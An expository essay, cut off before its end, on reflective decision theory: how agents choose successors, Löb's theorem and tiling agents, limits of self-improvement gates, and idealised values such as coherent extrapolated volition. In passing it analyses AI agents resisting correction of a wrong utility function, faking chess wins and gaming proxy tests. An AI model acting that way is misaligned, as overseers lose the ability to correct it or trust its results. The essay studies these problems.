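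The guarantee covers only situations the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor may be badly prepared for the results of a move the agent would never have made. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how. The agent may still cheat in other ways, such as altering the chessboard program to report false wins.

A realistic agent may also refuse changes that its designers want. It will resist correction if they gave it the wrong utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that stops learning. This is a problem for deriving humane values from people's present ones. If we treat someone's current preferences as a fixed utility function and ask which successor she would choose, any education that would change those preferences will look like damage to her.

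### Approving of one's own kind

Some agents would accept a successor that decides differently from them. A satisficer, for example, accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the agent can build either another satisficer, with an expected utility of 60, or a maximiser, with an expected utility of 90. It would accept either plan because both meet the threshold.

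Satisficing is reflectively consistent because a satisficer would approve of a successor that also satisfices. It is not reflectively stable, because that would require a satisficer to approve only of such successors. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* contrasts the satisficer with an AI that values only paperclips. That AI would build only other paperclip maximisers, so its utility function is stable.

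A satisficer with a threshold of 50 would approve both the maximiser, which scores 90, and the alternative, which scores 60. A theory based on what the satisficer would approve therefore gives two answers. Preferring the maximiser for its higher score would apply the maximiser's standard, which the satisficer doesn't use.

Whether maximising is stable depends on what we mean by a maximiser. If a table of saved routes gives the same answers with less computation, the parcel program has reason to replace itself with the table. The table is a maximiser only on the "as if" reading, so being a maximiser is more likely to be stable on that reading than on the structural one.

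### Why a causal decision theorist would replace itself

An agent that expects to meet predictors may not approve of its own type. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a causal decision theorist that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

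Once the copy exists, neither player's choice can affect the other's. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating has an expected value of 2p, while defecting has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Both players therefore defect and each get 1. But before the copying, the agent can make both players cooperate by editing the code they will share. It therefore edits itself to no longer be a causal decision theorist, because it then gets 2 instead of 1.

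An agent that reasons causally would choose a successor that still does poorly in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent edits itself on Monday. One predictor read its code on Sunday and another will read it on Tuesday, and both then offer it Newcomb's two boxes. By causal reasoning, the edit can influence only Tuesday's prediction, so the agent makes itself take one box from Tuesday's predictor, and averages $990,000. It still takes both boxes from Sunday's predictor, who could deduce the edit and this choice from the original code, and averages $11,000.

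Soares and Fallenstein showed that somebody could exploit this. In their example, a researcher obtains an AI's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI learns of the threat before he decides and has a chance to make itself refuse such demands. It reasons that he will consult his copy of the old code, which it can't change, and that if he releases the virus, refusing will cost it $50 million more than paying. It therefore remains willing to pay, and might even spend $49 million to avoid an edit that would have protected it. The researcher predicts that it will pay and releases the virus.

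Many decision theorists would not regard this as a failure of causal decision theory. They hold that it is rational to defect against an exact copy, because defecting is better whatever the copy does. But even they must accept that an agent's type and utility function do not determine which successor it would choose, which is awkward for reflective decision theory. The choice also depends on when the agent can edit itself. Suppose one of two identical causal decision theorists edits itself on Monday and the other on Friday. If a predictor reads both agents' code on Wednesday, the first will take one box from him and the second will take both.

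Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the world, has a similar problem. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost an investor $150 million. A reliable predictor learns the truth and asks the investor for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. Once the request arrives, refusing would prove there is a scandal, so an evidential decision theorist pays. Such an investor loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses only $0.6 million. The first investor would therefore have good reason to edit itself before any request arrives.

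An agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids these losses because it chooses a whole policy for responding to observations and treats that choice as determining what every copy of its algorithm does. Such an agent refuses to pay the researcher who has the virus. But the theory requires an account of what would have happened if an algorithm had given a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein reported that nobody had a fully satisfactory one.

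### The theorem that stable agents maximise expected utility

An online essay, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, proves that, under certain conditions, agents who would choose successors like themselves must maximise expected utility. Older arguments also connect expected utility with choices made over time. Hammond's (1988) *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* uses decision trees, which branch at each choice or chance event. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* outlines another argument, that agents who violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are disposed to make sequences of choices that are sure to leave them worse off than necessary. The online essay's theorem does not assume that an agent has preferences or wants to avoid losses.

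The agent faces scenarios. Each is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each act, over a fixed and finite set of outcomes. The theorem has two axioms:

- Consequentialism: the list of lotteries completely determines the probability with which the agent picks each act.
- Reflective stability: suppose the agent is a leader choosing a successor, who will then face a randomly drawn scenario. If some candidate would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must have the same overall result as picking that candidate.

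Consequentialism alone allows strange agents, including one that always picks the first act on a list. Stability excludes that agent, because it picks the wrong successor whenever the candidate like itself is listed second. Stability also excludes an agent that tosses a coin between coffee and tea. If the candidates are another coin-tosser and someone who always picks coffee, the agent tosses a coin between them, which raises the chance of coffee from 50% to 75%.

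The main step of the proof shows that a stable agent cannot reverse its choices. Suppose a leader picks tea in scenario 1, where coffee is available, but picks coffee in scenario 2, where tea is available. Consider two different choices of successor:

| Scenarios, each with probability ½ | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Acts like the leader: tea in 1, coffee in 2 | Picks tea in both |
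| 1 or 3, where every act leads to tea | Picks coffee in 1, gets tea in 3 | Acts like the leader: tea in both |

In both rows, the first candidate offers an even chance of coffee or tea, and the second offers tea for certain. A consequentialist leader must respond to both rows in the same way. But to be stable, it would have to pick the first candidate in one row and the second in the other, so this leader is not stable.

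The same argument applies to any way of shifting probability between outcomes. If a stable leader turns down a shift in one scenario, it can never turn down the opposite shift in another. The essay then treats lotteries as points in space and proves that the shifts the leader turns down form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also in the set. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat boundary separates this set from the set of opposite shifts. The direction at right angles to the boundary assigns a number to each outcome. These numbers are the leader's utility function, and the leader always picks a lottery that goes as far as possible in that direction.

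Some shifts may lie exactly on the boundary. A second utility function must then break the tie, followed by a third if necessary, and so on. The theorem's maximisers can therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The converse follows from the calculation of V(B), which shows that a successor that chooses as the leader would is at least as good as any other by the leader's utilities.

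Utilities may depend only on a fixed set of outcomes, which rules out the trivial utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is also ruled out. But the proof assumes consequentialism, which excludes many agents. For example, a program that takes the same road it took yesterday does not qualify, because its choice depends on what happened yesterday as well as on today's prospects.

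Someone who wants to keep her promises for their own sake does not qualify either. We could try to count keeping the promise as part of the outcome, but the theorem covers every assignment of lotteries to acts, including ones in which breaking the promise is certain to lead to the outcome in which she kept it.

The setup also excludes predictors, because it requires the chance of each scenario to be the same whichever successor the leader picks. Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to the successor's code, so the theorem does not apply to Newcomb's problem, which makes causal decision theorists replace themselves.

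Among the agents it covers, the theorem identifies those that would stay as they are, but it does not determine what an unstable agent would become. For example, a coin-tosser may pick a maximiser as its successor, but which maximiser it gets and what utilities that maximiser has depend on the candidates and the toss.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants a successor better at reasoning than itself cannot predict all of the successor's choices, so it needs a general reason to trust them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve of building very similar agents, which approve of building more, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The paper models trust as mathematical proof.

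Yudkowsky explained in the online discussion of the paper why testing would not be enough. If an AI rewrites itself many times, even a small independent chance of disaster at each rewrite adds up, whereas a valid proof from true axioms carries no such risk. With a 0.1% chance per rewrite, for example, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%.

Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It does not know which actions the successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will have proved each of them safe in T. To approve the successor, the agent therefore needs to prove in T, for every action b, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.

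Löb's theorem makes this disastrous. Let P be any statement, and write □P for "T proves P". The theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Its proof uses three facts about ordinary systems of arithmetic. If T proves P, it also proves □P. T proves that □(P → Q) implies □P → □Q. And T proves □P → □□P. Statements in such systems can also refer to their own provability, so there is a statement L that is equivalent in T to □L → P. If T proves □P → P, the argument is:

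1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the definition of L.
2. T proves □L → □(□L → P), because it can prove that it proved step 1.
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. T proves □L → □P, because □L implies □□L.
5. T proves □L → P, because □P implies P by assumption.
6. Step 5 is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore □L.
7. T proves P, from steps 5 and 6.

If the agent trusts its successor's proofs that an act b is safe, it can itself prove that b is safe, whatever b is. It could then approve an act that destroys everything it values. If it extended the same trust to all statements, it could prove that 0 = 1. The successor may be perfectly reliable, but the agent cannot prove this in its own theory T unless T is inconsistent, which would make its proofs worthless.

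*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem also arises in standard logics of knowledge and belief. These logics satisfy the same conditions as provability in arithmetic, so they become inconsistent when they include statements that refer to themselves. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two others that avoid the problem.

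### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is a sequence of formal systems. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄. But each successor uses a weaker system than its builder, so after five replacements the agent uses T₀ and cannot trust another successor.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a way to avoid running out of levels. Every agent in the chain reasons in the same formal system, but each agent's standard for approving acts includes a number κ, which one can think of as very large and unspecified. Later agents seem to follow stricter standards, so each agent can accept the next one's choices. But because κ has no definite value, the standards are effectively equivalent. According to the paper,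 the system is nonstandard, and a standard solution probably does not exist.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also showed that technical methods could avoid the obstacle, though they thought these methods only partly resolved the underlying puzzles. They extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent does not fully know, but had only a very crude extension for uncertain environments. New information can lower a probability, though it doesn't invalidate a proof. An agent might be 99% confident that a design is safe, and its successor might then learn something that lowers that confidence to 5%.

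A real agent has too little computing power to check every possible successor and find the best one, but accepting any successor that is good enough is too weak a standard. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help, but Yudkowsky thought its criterion for comparing the old and new code was not specified well enough.

One critic asked why this model should matter when there were so many other ways to model a self-improving system, such as a national economy or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring. Yudkowsky answered that the point of a first formalisation is to make its failures easy to state. He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description would be far from a working chess computer, but someone who could not give it would be confused about chess. His reply is a better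 argument for doing the research than for trusting the formalism, since an actual AI may not rely on proofs when it changes itself.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, replace certainty with probability. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above 50%, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle handles this by answering at random, so that the chance is exactly 50% and neither answer is wrong. Agents with such an oracle can reason about others as powerful as themselves, including possible successors. However, no computer can implement the full oracle.

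Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a very slow algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. If the probabilities are used as prices for bets, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the algorithm comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, if it learned that it would later be at least 90% confident in a statement, it would now be at least about 90% confident too. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the trust is approximate and short of certainty. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and trusting a successor's beliefs is not enough to show that its decisions will be good.

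### Trusting self-improvement in 2025 and 2026

Work on tiling continues on a small scale. *Understanding Trust project update* describes a spring 2025 project with four mentees and the regular meetings that continued after it. Two of the mentees became co-authors of the paper *Understanding Trust*. In *Abram Demski*, his outline for the MATS research training programme, the agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. *Embedded Agency* had already identified the harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder but must still serve its builder's goals.

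A related limit applies to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. In many of these systems, an automated gate accepts or rejects each change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the goal is to print 1 and the current program prints 0. A proposed replacement can include a copy of the gate, use it to work out whether the gate will accept the replacement, and print 0 if so and 1 if not. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

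Safe self-improvement is still possible. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a harmful change, and a less extreme gate could accept only the improvements it can verify. The agent would have to miss some other improvements, so it may never reach the successor that is best by its own standards, even if one exists.

Moser and colleagues also proved that letting the gate use randomness does not help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. A gate can be fully reliable if it has a limited number of proposals to check and a time limit for each test, but only about performance within that limit. Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of changes that each raise the test score and lower the true score. A small gap between an agent's test and its goal can therefore grow as the agent repeatedly replaces itself.

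A good first successor does not guarantee good later ones either. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) concerns systems that change the software around a fixed language model. It constructs two cases with the same initial agent, the same tests and the same first successor. In one example of such a pair, the first successor succeeds at two of four tasks, up from one. The next change adds a third success in one case but none in the other, and no measurement at the start could distinguish the two cases.

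### When approval is not enough

Even if an agent could verify its successor perfectly, its approval would not show that it had chosen the right one. The parcel program that assigns 0 to a lost parcel and the one that assigns −10 each rate their own choice of road above the other's, so each would keep its own utility function. Yudkowsky (2016) calls a feature like this a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, because an AI with either version would want to keep the one it has.

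Mistakes can persist in the same way. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that a process that starts with an error and judges its results by its own standards can settle on the wrong standards. If the parcel program's utilities contained a typo, the program would use those faulty utilities to judge any correction.

A miser who could take a pill to become generous may refuse it, just as a generous man may refuse a pill that would make him a miser. If the miser should still change by his own standards, the reason cannot be that he would choose to. The reason might be that he would take the pill if he knew more, but he can consistently refuse to be guided by what he would choose then.

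## What makes a successor ideal and not merely chosen

The miser's refusal of the pill shows which successor he would choose, but not which one he ought to have. Anyone who thinks he should take the pill by his own standards needs an idealisation. This is a rule that starts from an agent's actual beliefs and values and produces better ones, whether or not the agent now agrees that they are better.

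An idealisation can correct an agent's beliefs, which helps it get what it already wants, or change its ends, on the grounds that it would want something else after enough reflection. Correcting beliefs is fairly uncontroversial, and most of the dispute is about whether any one way of changing ends is the right one.

### Fred, the diamond and Steve

The usual example of correcting beliefs comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition".

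For an expected-utility maximiser, the correction keeps the agent's utilities and replaces its probabilities with the true ones. Suppose Fred assigns utility 1 to getting the diamond and 0 to missing it, and is 90% sure that it is in box A rather than box B. He gives box A an expected utility of 0.9 and box B 0.1. If the diamond is actually in box B, the corrected figures are 0 and 1.

The operation requires that someone has already separated Fred's beliefs from his utilities. Yudkowsky described it again in a comment on an article about idealised preferences by Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88. In his example, a man is about to drink bleach that he thinks is water. An AI builds a model that predicts his decisions, replaces the model's beliefs about the world with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. It then gives him water. But a model can predict perfectly that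 he will drink the bleach without showing which part of the model represents his mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about this difficulty. Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of a human would be messy, and that adding knowledge and running it forward might not produce a coherent utility function.

Changes to an agent's ends are a harder case. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says it's because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If that hope would deepen over the years until his old plan horrified him, Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

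More facts about Steve would not be enough to reach this verdict. The idealisation sides with one of Fred's desires against another, and a Fred who kept the hatred and dropped the scruple could be just as consistent. The argument for the peaceful Fred is that the actual Fred wishes he were that person. The standard is still Fred's own, but it now comes from what he wants to want. (June Ku's construction also relies on such higher-order preferences.)

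### What a person would want with full information

Philosophers have tried to define a person's good in this way since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Loeb (1995) traces the theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection with what could move her, and that the motivations she would have with full information are better than the ones she has in ignorance.

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", by which he meant repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Suppose the miser began to hoard during a poor childhood, and now spends some weeks picturing what his money does in the bank and what it could do elsewhere. By Brandt's test, his love of hoarding is rational only if it survives this exercise.

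Peter Railton (1986) identified a person's good with what her fully informed, error-free counterpart would want her to want in her actual situation. He did not use the counterpart's desires for herself, because the two can need different things. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look it up. Rosati (1995) calls accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

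In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing a thing to mean desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to mean the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He also asked who "we" are, since people may differ in what they are disposed to value.

Michael Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) explained that such theories are attractive because they allow people to have beliefs about what is right and connect believing an act right with wanting to do it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that we have reason to do what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do, and that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he is right, the miser and the generous man have the same ideal successor.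 A well-informed and consistent AI that wants only paperclips is an obvious counterexample, unless "fully rational" rules out such an aim. Brandt, Railton and Lewis do not need everyone to converge, so they have to accept that an idealised miser may remain a miser.

### Arguments against the informed advisor

David Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* asks whether anyone could be in a position to give the advice. The main argument is:

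1. An advisor can rank the lives open to a person only if it knows what each of them is like.
2. It can know what some lives are like only by living them.
3. If it lives them in turn and remembers each one, its memories will distort the later ones. Nobody can find out what it is like to know only one village while remembering forty cities.
4. If it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all its memories at the end, it judges the lives from a point of view that may be very unlike the ones from which it lived them.
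5. Therefore no advisor is in a position to rank all the lives.

Sobel added that an idealised person might give different advice at different times, or go mad from repeated amnesia. The idealised person might also find ordinary life so poor by comparison that she advises her actual self to die. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits these accounts remove play a basic part in how we come to value things.

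In reply, Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's paper, rejects the assumption that the advisor must never err. Any ethical system can face cases too hard to compute, so this requirement would exclude every system. Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend a similar position. They would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and by different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament that votes and trades. No member has to live every life, so the amnesia is unnecessary. They admit that the parliament might still vote for death, and that choosing members at random could fill it with the insane.

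Such errors are tolerable if the advisor's verdict is only evidence about what is good for the person. But if her good is whatever the advisor would recommend, there is no separate fact for the advisor to get wrong. Defenders of a theory of ideal successors therefore cannot answer Sobel's argument just by calling the parliament an approximation, because they still have to say what it approximates. One commenter on the reconstruction had the better answer that if some well-informed selves prefer one life and others prefer another, perhaps neither life is better for the person. This is plausible, but it means that idealisation may produce only a partial ranking.

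Rosati's argument is about authority. As Norlin (1995) reports in a review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The argument then runs:

1. A verdict on what is good for a person must carry some authority for her.
2. Full-information accounts identify her with her current motivations, and choose her advisor by adding information to them.
3. She may hold ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with those motivations.
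4. Therefore her advisor may be someone whose judgement she has no reason to accept.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motivations, so the advisor will inherit them. This answers the third premise in Fred's case, because his wish to be free of hatred is as much a part of him as the hatred. But neither this reply nor more information about Steve determines how much an ideal should count against a strong desire it condemns.

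Don Loeb doubts that a fully informed person could exist. To know what every possible life is like, she would have to learn for many lifetimes and hold more in mind than any human can. A being that could do this would no longer follow the laws of human psychology, which we need to say what she would want. So there may be no fact about what she would want with full information. Gwern answers that the laws of physics permit larger minds, regardless of the laws of psychology. But physics permits many different larger minds, and two ways of enlarging the same brain might produce different desires.

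David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks our attitudes create value should idealise those attitudes at all. We replace a watch's battery because the right time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery would be no improvement. Correcting Fred's beliefs is justified in the same way, because the diamond is in box B whatever he thinks. The only comparable justification for changing his ends is that he wants to change in that way.

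### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal applies idealisation to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler plan if they thought faster. Fred would spare Steve, whom he wants to kill, if he were more the person he wished he was. The proposal includes growing up together because people improve partly through one another's company, and a person extrapolated alone in a padded cell might turn out badly.

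Further clauses cover what the AI does with the results. It acts where extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where they diverge. It also lets people's wishes decide which of their desires to extrapolate, and whether to replace the method itself. Three quantities describe how far the AI can rely on a result:

- Spread is unpredictability. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
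- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone may not want a banana if he gets one, and complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's preference for box B is at short distance and his wish to spare Steve at medium distance. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. He also wanted distance to weaken positive instructions faster than warnings. For example, an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. While writing the essay,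 he decided that such rules might make it too hard for humanity to adopt a better method, and he stopped insisting on putting them in the AI's starting instructions.

If the miser is only one conversation away from accepting the pill, we can say with some confidence that he is mistaken now. But if he would accept it only after a change he can't now understand, the claim that he already wants it is much weaker.

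Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky expected knowledge to settle many disputes. He also thought that hatreds would tend to cancel out, because enemies hate each other, while goodwill towards everyone would add up. But he admitted that if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to forbid this in advance, because programmers who write in the outcome they prefer take the decision away from humanity. His safeguard was a person who could switch the process off but not steer it.

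The result could also be "Humanity wants nothing," in which case the AI must stop rather than force an answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, illustrates the likely pattern by suggesting that nearly all extrapolated humans might want to avoid becoming paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

Recent critics object to treating extrapolated wishes as final. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approves of some benevolent deception. The paper proposes that no wish should override honesty and lawfulness, because almost any set of goals depends on them. These constraints may be a good way to build an AI, but they would hold whatever a particular agent's own standards were, so they would not tell us that agent's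 ideal successor. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption behind the whole approach, that a hypothetical state expresses our values more truly than our present, messy preferences do.

### Renormalisation

Yudkowsky borrowed the word "renormalise" from physics, where it means redefining a particle's properties to include the effects of its own interactions. In the 2004 essay, the AI's method of extrapolation renormalises. The programmers write a first version, the AI uses it to work out which method humanity would prefer, and the preferred method replaces the first.

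Porter later applied the metaphor to the human decision procedure, which he had long wanted to improve by its own criteria. He supposed that this procedure is either universal or a template that individuals fill in differently, and that it comes from our genes and perhaps partly from upbringing. The criteria might include the procedure's way of judging moral questions. He acknowledged that some details were his own interpretation. His version is closer to reflective decision theory because it is about improving the agent's decision-making.

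Both versions seem circular, since they use a standard to choose the standard. Yudkowsky's answer was to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then what that wiser self would choose, and so on. He ruled out asking what you would choose if you were wiser, because that presupposes a definition of wisdom. In symbols, let P₀ be the present procedure and let Pₙ₊₁ be the procedure that Pₙ selects to replace it. The process ends if it reaches a P\* that selects itself.

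This removes the logical circle, but the result can still depend on the starting point. Suppose a person judges moral questions by two standards, impartiality with weight w and loyalty to her own group with weight 1 − w. She uses the same two standards to reconsider their weights. Each recommends itself, and the heavier one is more persuasive, so that after each round:

new w = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

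If she starts at 0.6, her weight on impartiality rises to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96, approaching 1. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31, 0.16 and then 0.04, approaching 0. If she starts at exactly 0.5, it stays there. She would approve of herself at any of these end points, and she reaches each one by criteria she already had.

The order in which she reflects can matter too. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and has two books to read. One argues for impartiality and raises a reader's weight by 0.2 unless it is already below 0.5. The other argues for loyalty and lowers a reader's weight by 0.2 unless it is already above 0.5. If she reads the book on impartiality first, she moves to 0.7 and the other book has no effect. In the other order, she ends at 0.3. She has read both books either way, so there is no single answer to what she would think with full information. An early critic of CEV on LessWrong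 similarly argued that a person's moods could influence which arguments they come to trust.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) states the general worry as a dilemma. Preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, so people will disagree about them too. Appealing to higher-order preferences to settle each disagreement either stops at an arbitrary point or never stops. Yudkowsky's iteration may well stop at a point that is not arbitrary to the agent who reaches it, but the agent might have reached a different point if it had started elsewhere.

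Yudkowsky wrote that different initial methods might lead to different self-consistent end points, and that he did not mind as long as we ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". That is a reasonable attitude for someone trying to avert a disaster, but it requires a standard of niceness independent of the end points, since each is best by its own criterion.

### Ancient Rome, and whose values to idealise

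Porter's universal template also raises the question of what belongs to the type and what is a trait. The question came up in one online discussion of whether an AI that locked in ancient Roman values would have been a success for the Romans. One participant thought it obviously would, for a Roman who held those values. Another replied that Roman values would not survive reflection, and compared the plan to a five-year-old committing himself to a career.

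A third participant pointed out that values can change over time without reflection. If one country conquers another, the descendants of the defeated may hold the conquerors' values a century later, but we can't learn from this what a citizen would have concluded before the invasion if he had thought for longer. So we can't infer the ideal successor of an ancient Roman from the opinions of modern Romans. The same participant expected people from different periods and cultures to reach quite different conclusions. Another said that his own CEV, his wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would all differ.

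Porter answered that this depends on what the procedure takes as input. At some level of abstraction, the four minds are the same and differ from non-human minds. One procedure would identify the standard human architecture and work out the best world for that kind of mind, ignoring whatever distinguishes Biden from Putin. Another would start from one person's current values and would probably produce a different future for each of them. He thought the original proposal was closer to the first. The participant who gave the four examples doubted that a standard architecture exists, and said that the result would not be his CEV in any useful sense.

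The 2004 essay supports Porter less than he suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind, although he allowed that many of the details might not matter. He mentioned extrapolating an "idealized generic human" only as a fallback.

In the example of the two standards, the type is the rule for revising weights and the trait is the starting weight. The rule limits a person's final weight on impartiality to 0, 0.5 or 1, and the starting weight determines which. If humans are like this, idealising their shared architecture yields a list of possible successors but no way to choose between them.

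Using an average human would not solve the problem, because the result depends on whether we combine people before or after we idealise them. Suppose three people start at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. If we idealise each one separately, they end at 1, 1 and 0, so two of the three favour complete impartiality. If we average them first, we get 0.47, which ends at 0.

Yudkowsky had a practical reason for starting with humanity as a whole. If the AI began by granting each individual's wish, the programmers would have to settle permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. A collective could later hand everything over to individuals, but he thought the reverse was impossible. He also worried that a six-month-old's mind, extrapolated on its own, might not want to grow into a human adult, because the expectation that it will do so is in its parents and its genes. On that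 view, even idealising a single person requires some standard from outside that person's present mind.

### Whether any procedure is privileged

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took it as his best guess that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He then argued that this view cannot provide the authoritative standard that people want from it:

1. On this view, there is no independent truth about a person's values for the procedure to track. The right procedure makes its own output correct.
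2. Different procedures can give different outputs, so something has to make one of them right.
3. The facts about the world cannot do this, because they do not determine how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or in which order to learn things.
4. The person's actual attitudes cannot reliably do it, because she may be torn about procedures as well as about everything else. She may also be mistaken about which procedure to trust.
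5. Her idealised attitudes cannot do it without circularity, because we need a procedure to find out what they are.
6. Therefore no procedure is privileged.

Carlsmith illustrates the third premise by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that carry out a computation he cannot explain, and regards a world of happy puppies as a terrible mistake. The actual Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies. He would agree about the machines if he went through the process that created this being, but he would also become an egoist if he read a novel that turns every reader into one, even if the novel contained no false statements. He therefore needs to know which changes in his views are insights and which are brainwashing.

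A successor's approval of the procedure that produced it does not show that the procedure was a good one, because a victim of successful brainwashing would also be grateful. The reasons reflective stability is too weak a test for successors also count against using it to choose procedures. More thinking time doesn't settle the choice either, because if ten copies of a person check her reasoning for a thousand years, we can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies for a million years.

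A good reply, which Carlsmith considers, is to tolerate some vagueness. We can call people bald without knowing exactly how few hairs it takes. Many procedures may agree on the important questions. For example, hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would want to spend his life eating bricks. Defenders of CEV argue similarly that an AI should act only where the extrapolations agree. One defender would even accept a random choice among sensible procedures, such as letting a thousand copies of a thoughtful person deliberate until a large majority supports a plan.

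This reply seems right when the sensible procedures agree. If they all have the smoker giving up cigarettes, she has a reason to quit that doesn't depend on choosing between them. But the reply replaces the ideal successor with a set of acceptable ones. If the miser becomes generous under half of the sensible procedures, there may be no fact about whether he should take the pill. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that someone with no firm values loses little by deferring to a procedure, whereas someone with strong convictions may lose what she thinks worth fighting for.

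Carlsmith concluded that a person has to decide which hypothetical selves to listen to, and that these decisions partly create her values. She can reject a self even if every procedure converges on it. If so, reflective decision theory cannot derive her ideal successor from a description of her before she decides.

### Deliberation without a type or a trait

In 2012 Paul Christiano gave a mathematical definition of an ideal that avoids describing the agent's type and traits at all. It formalises what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying a process that would find the right values instead of listing them. The definition has three steps:

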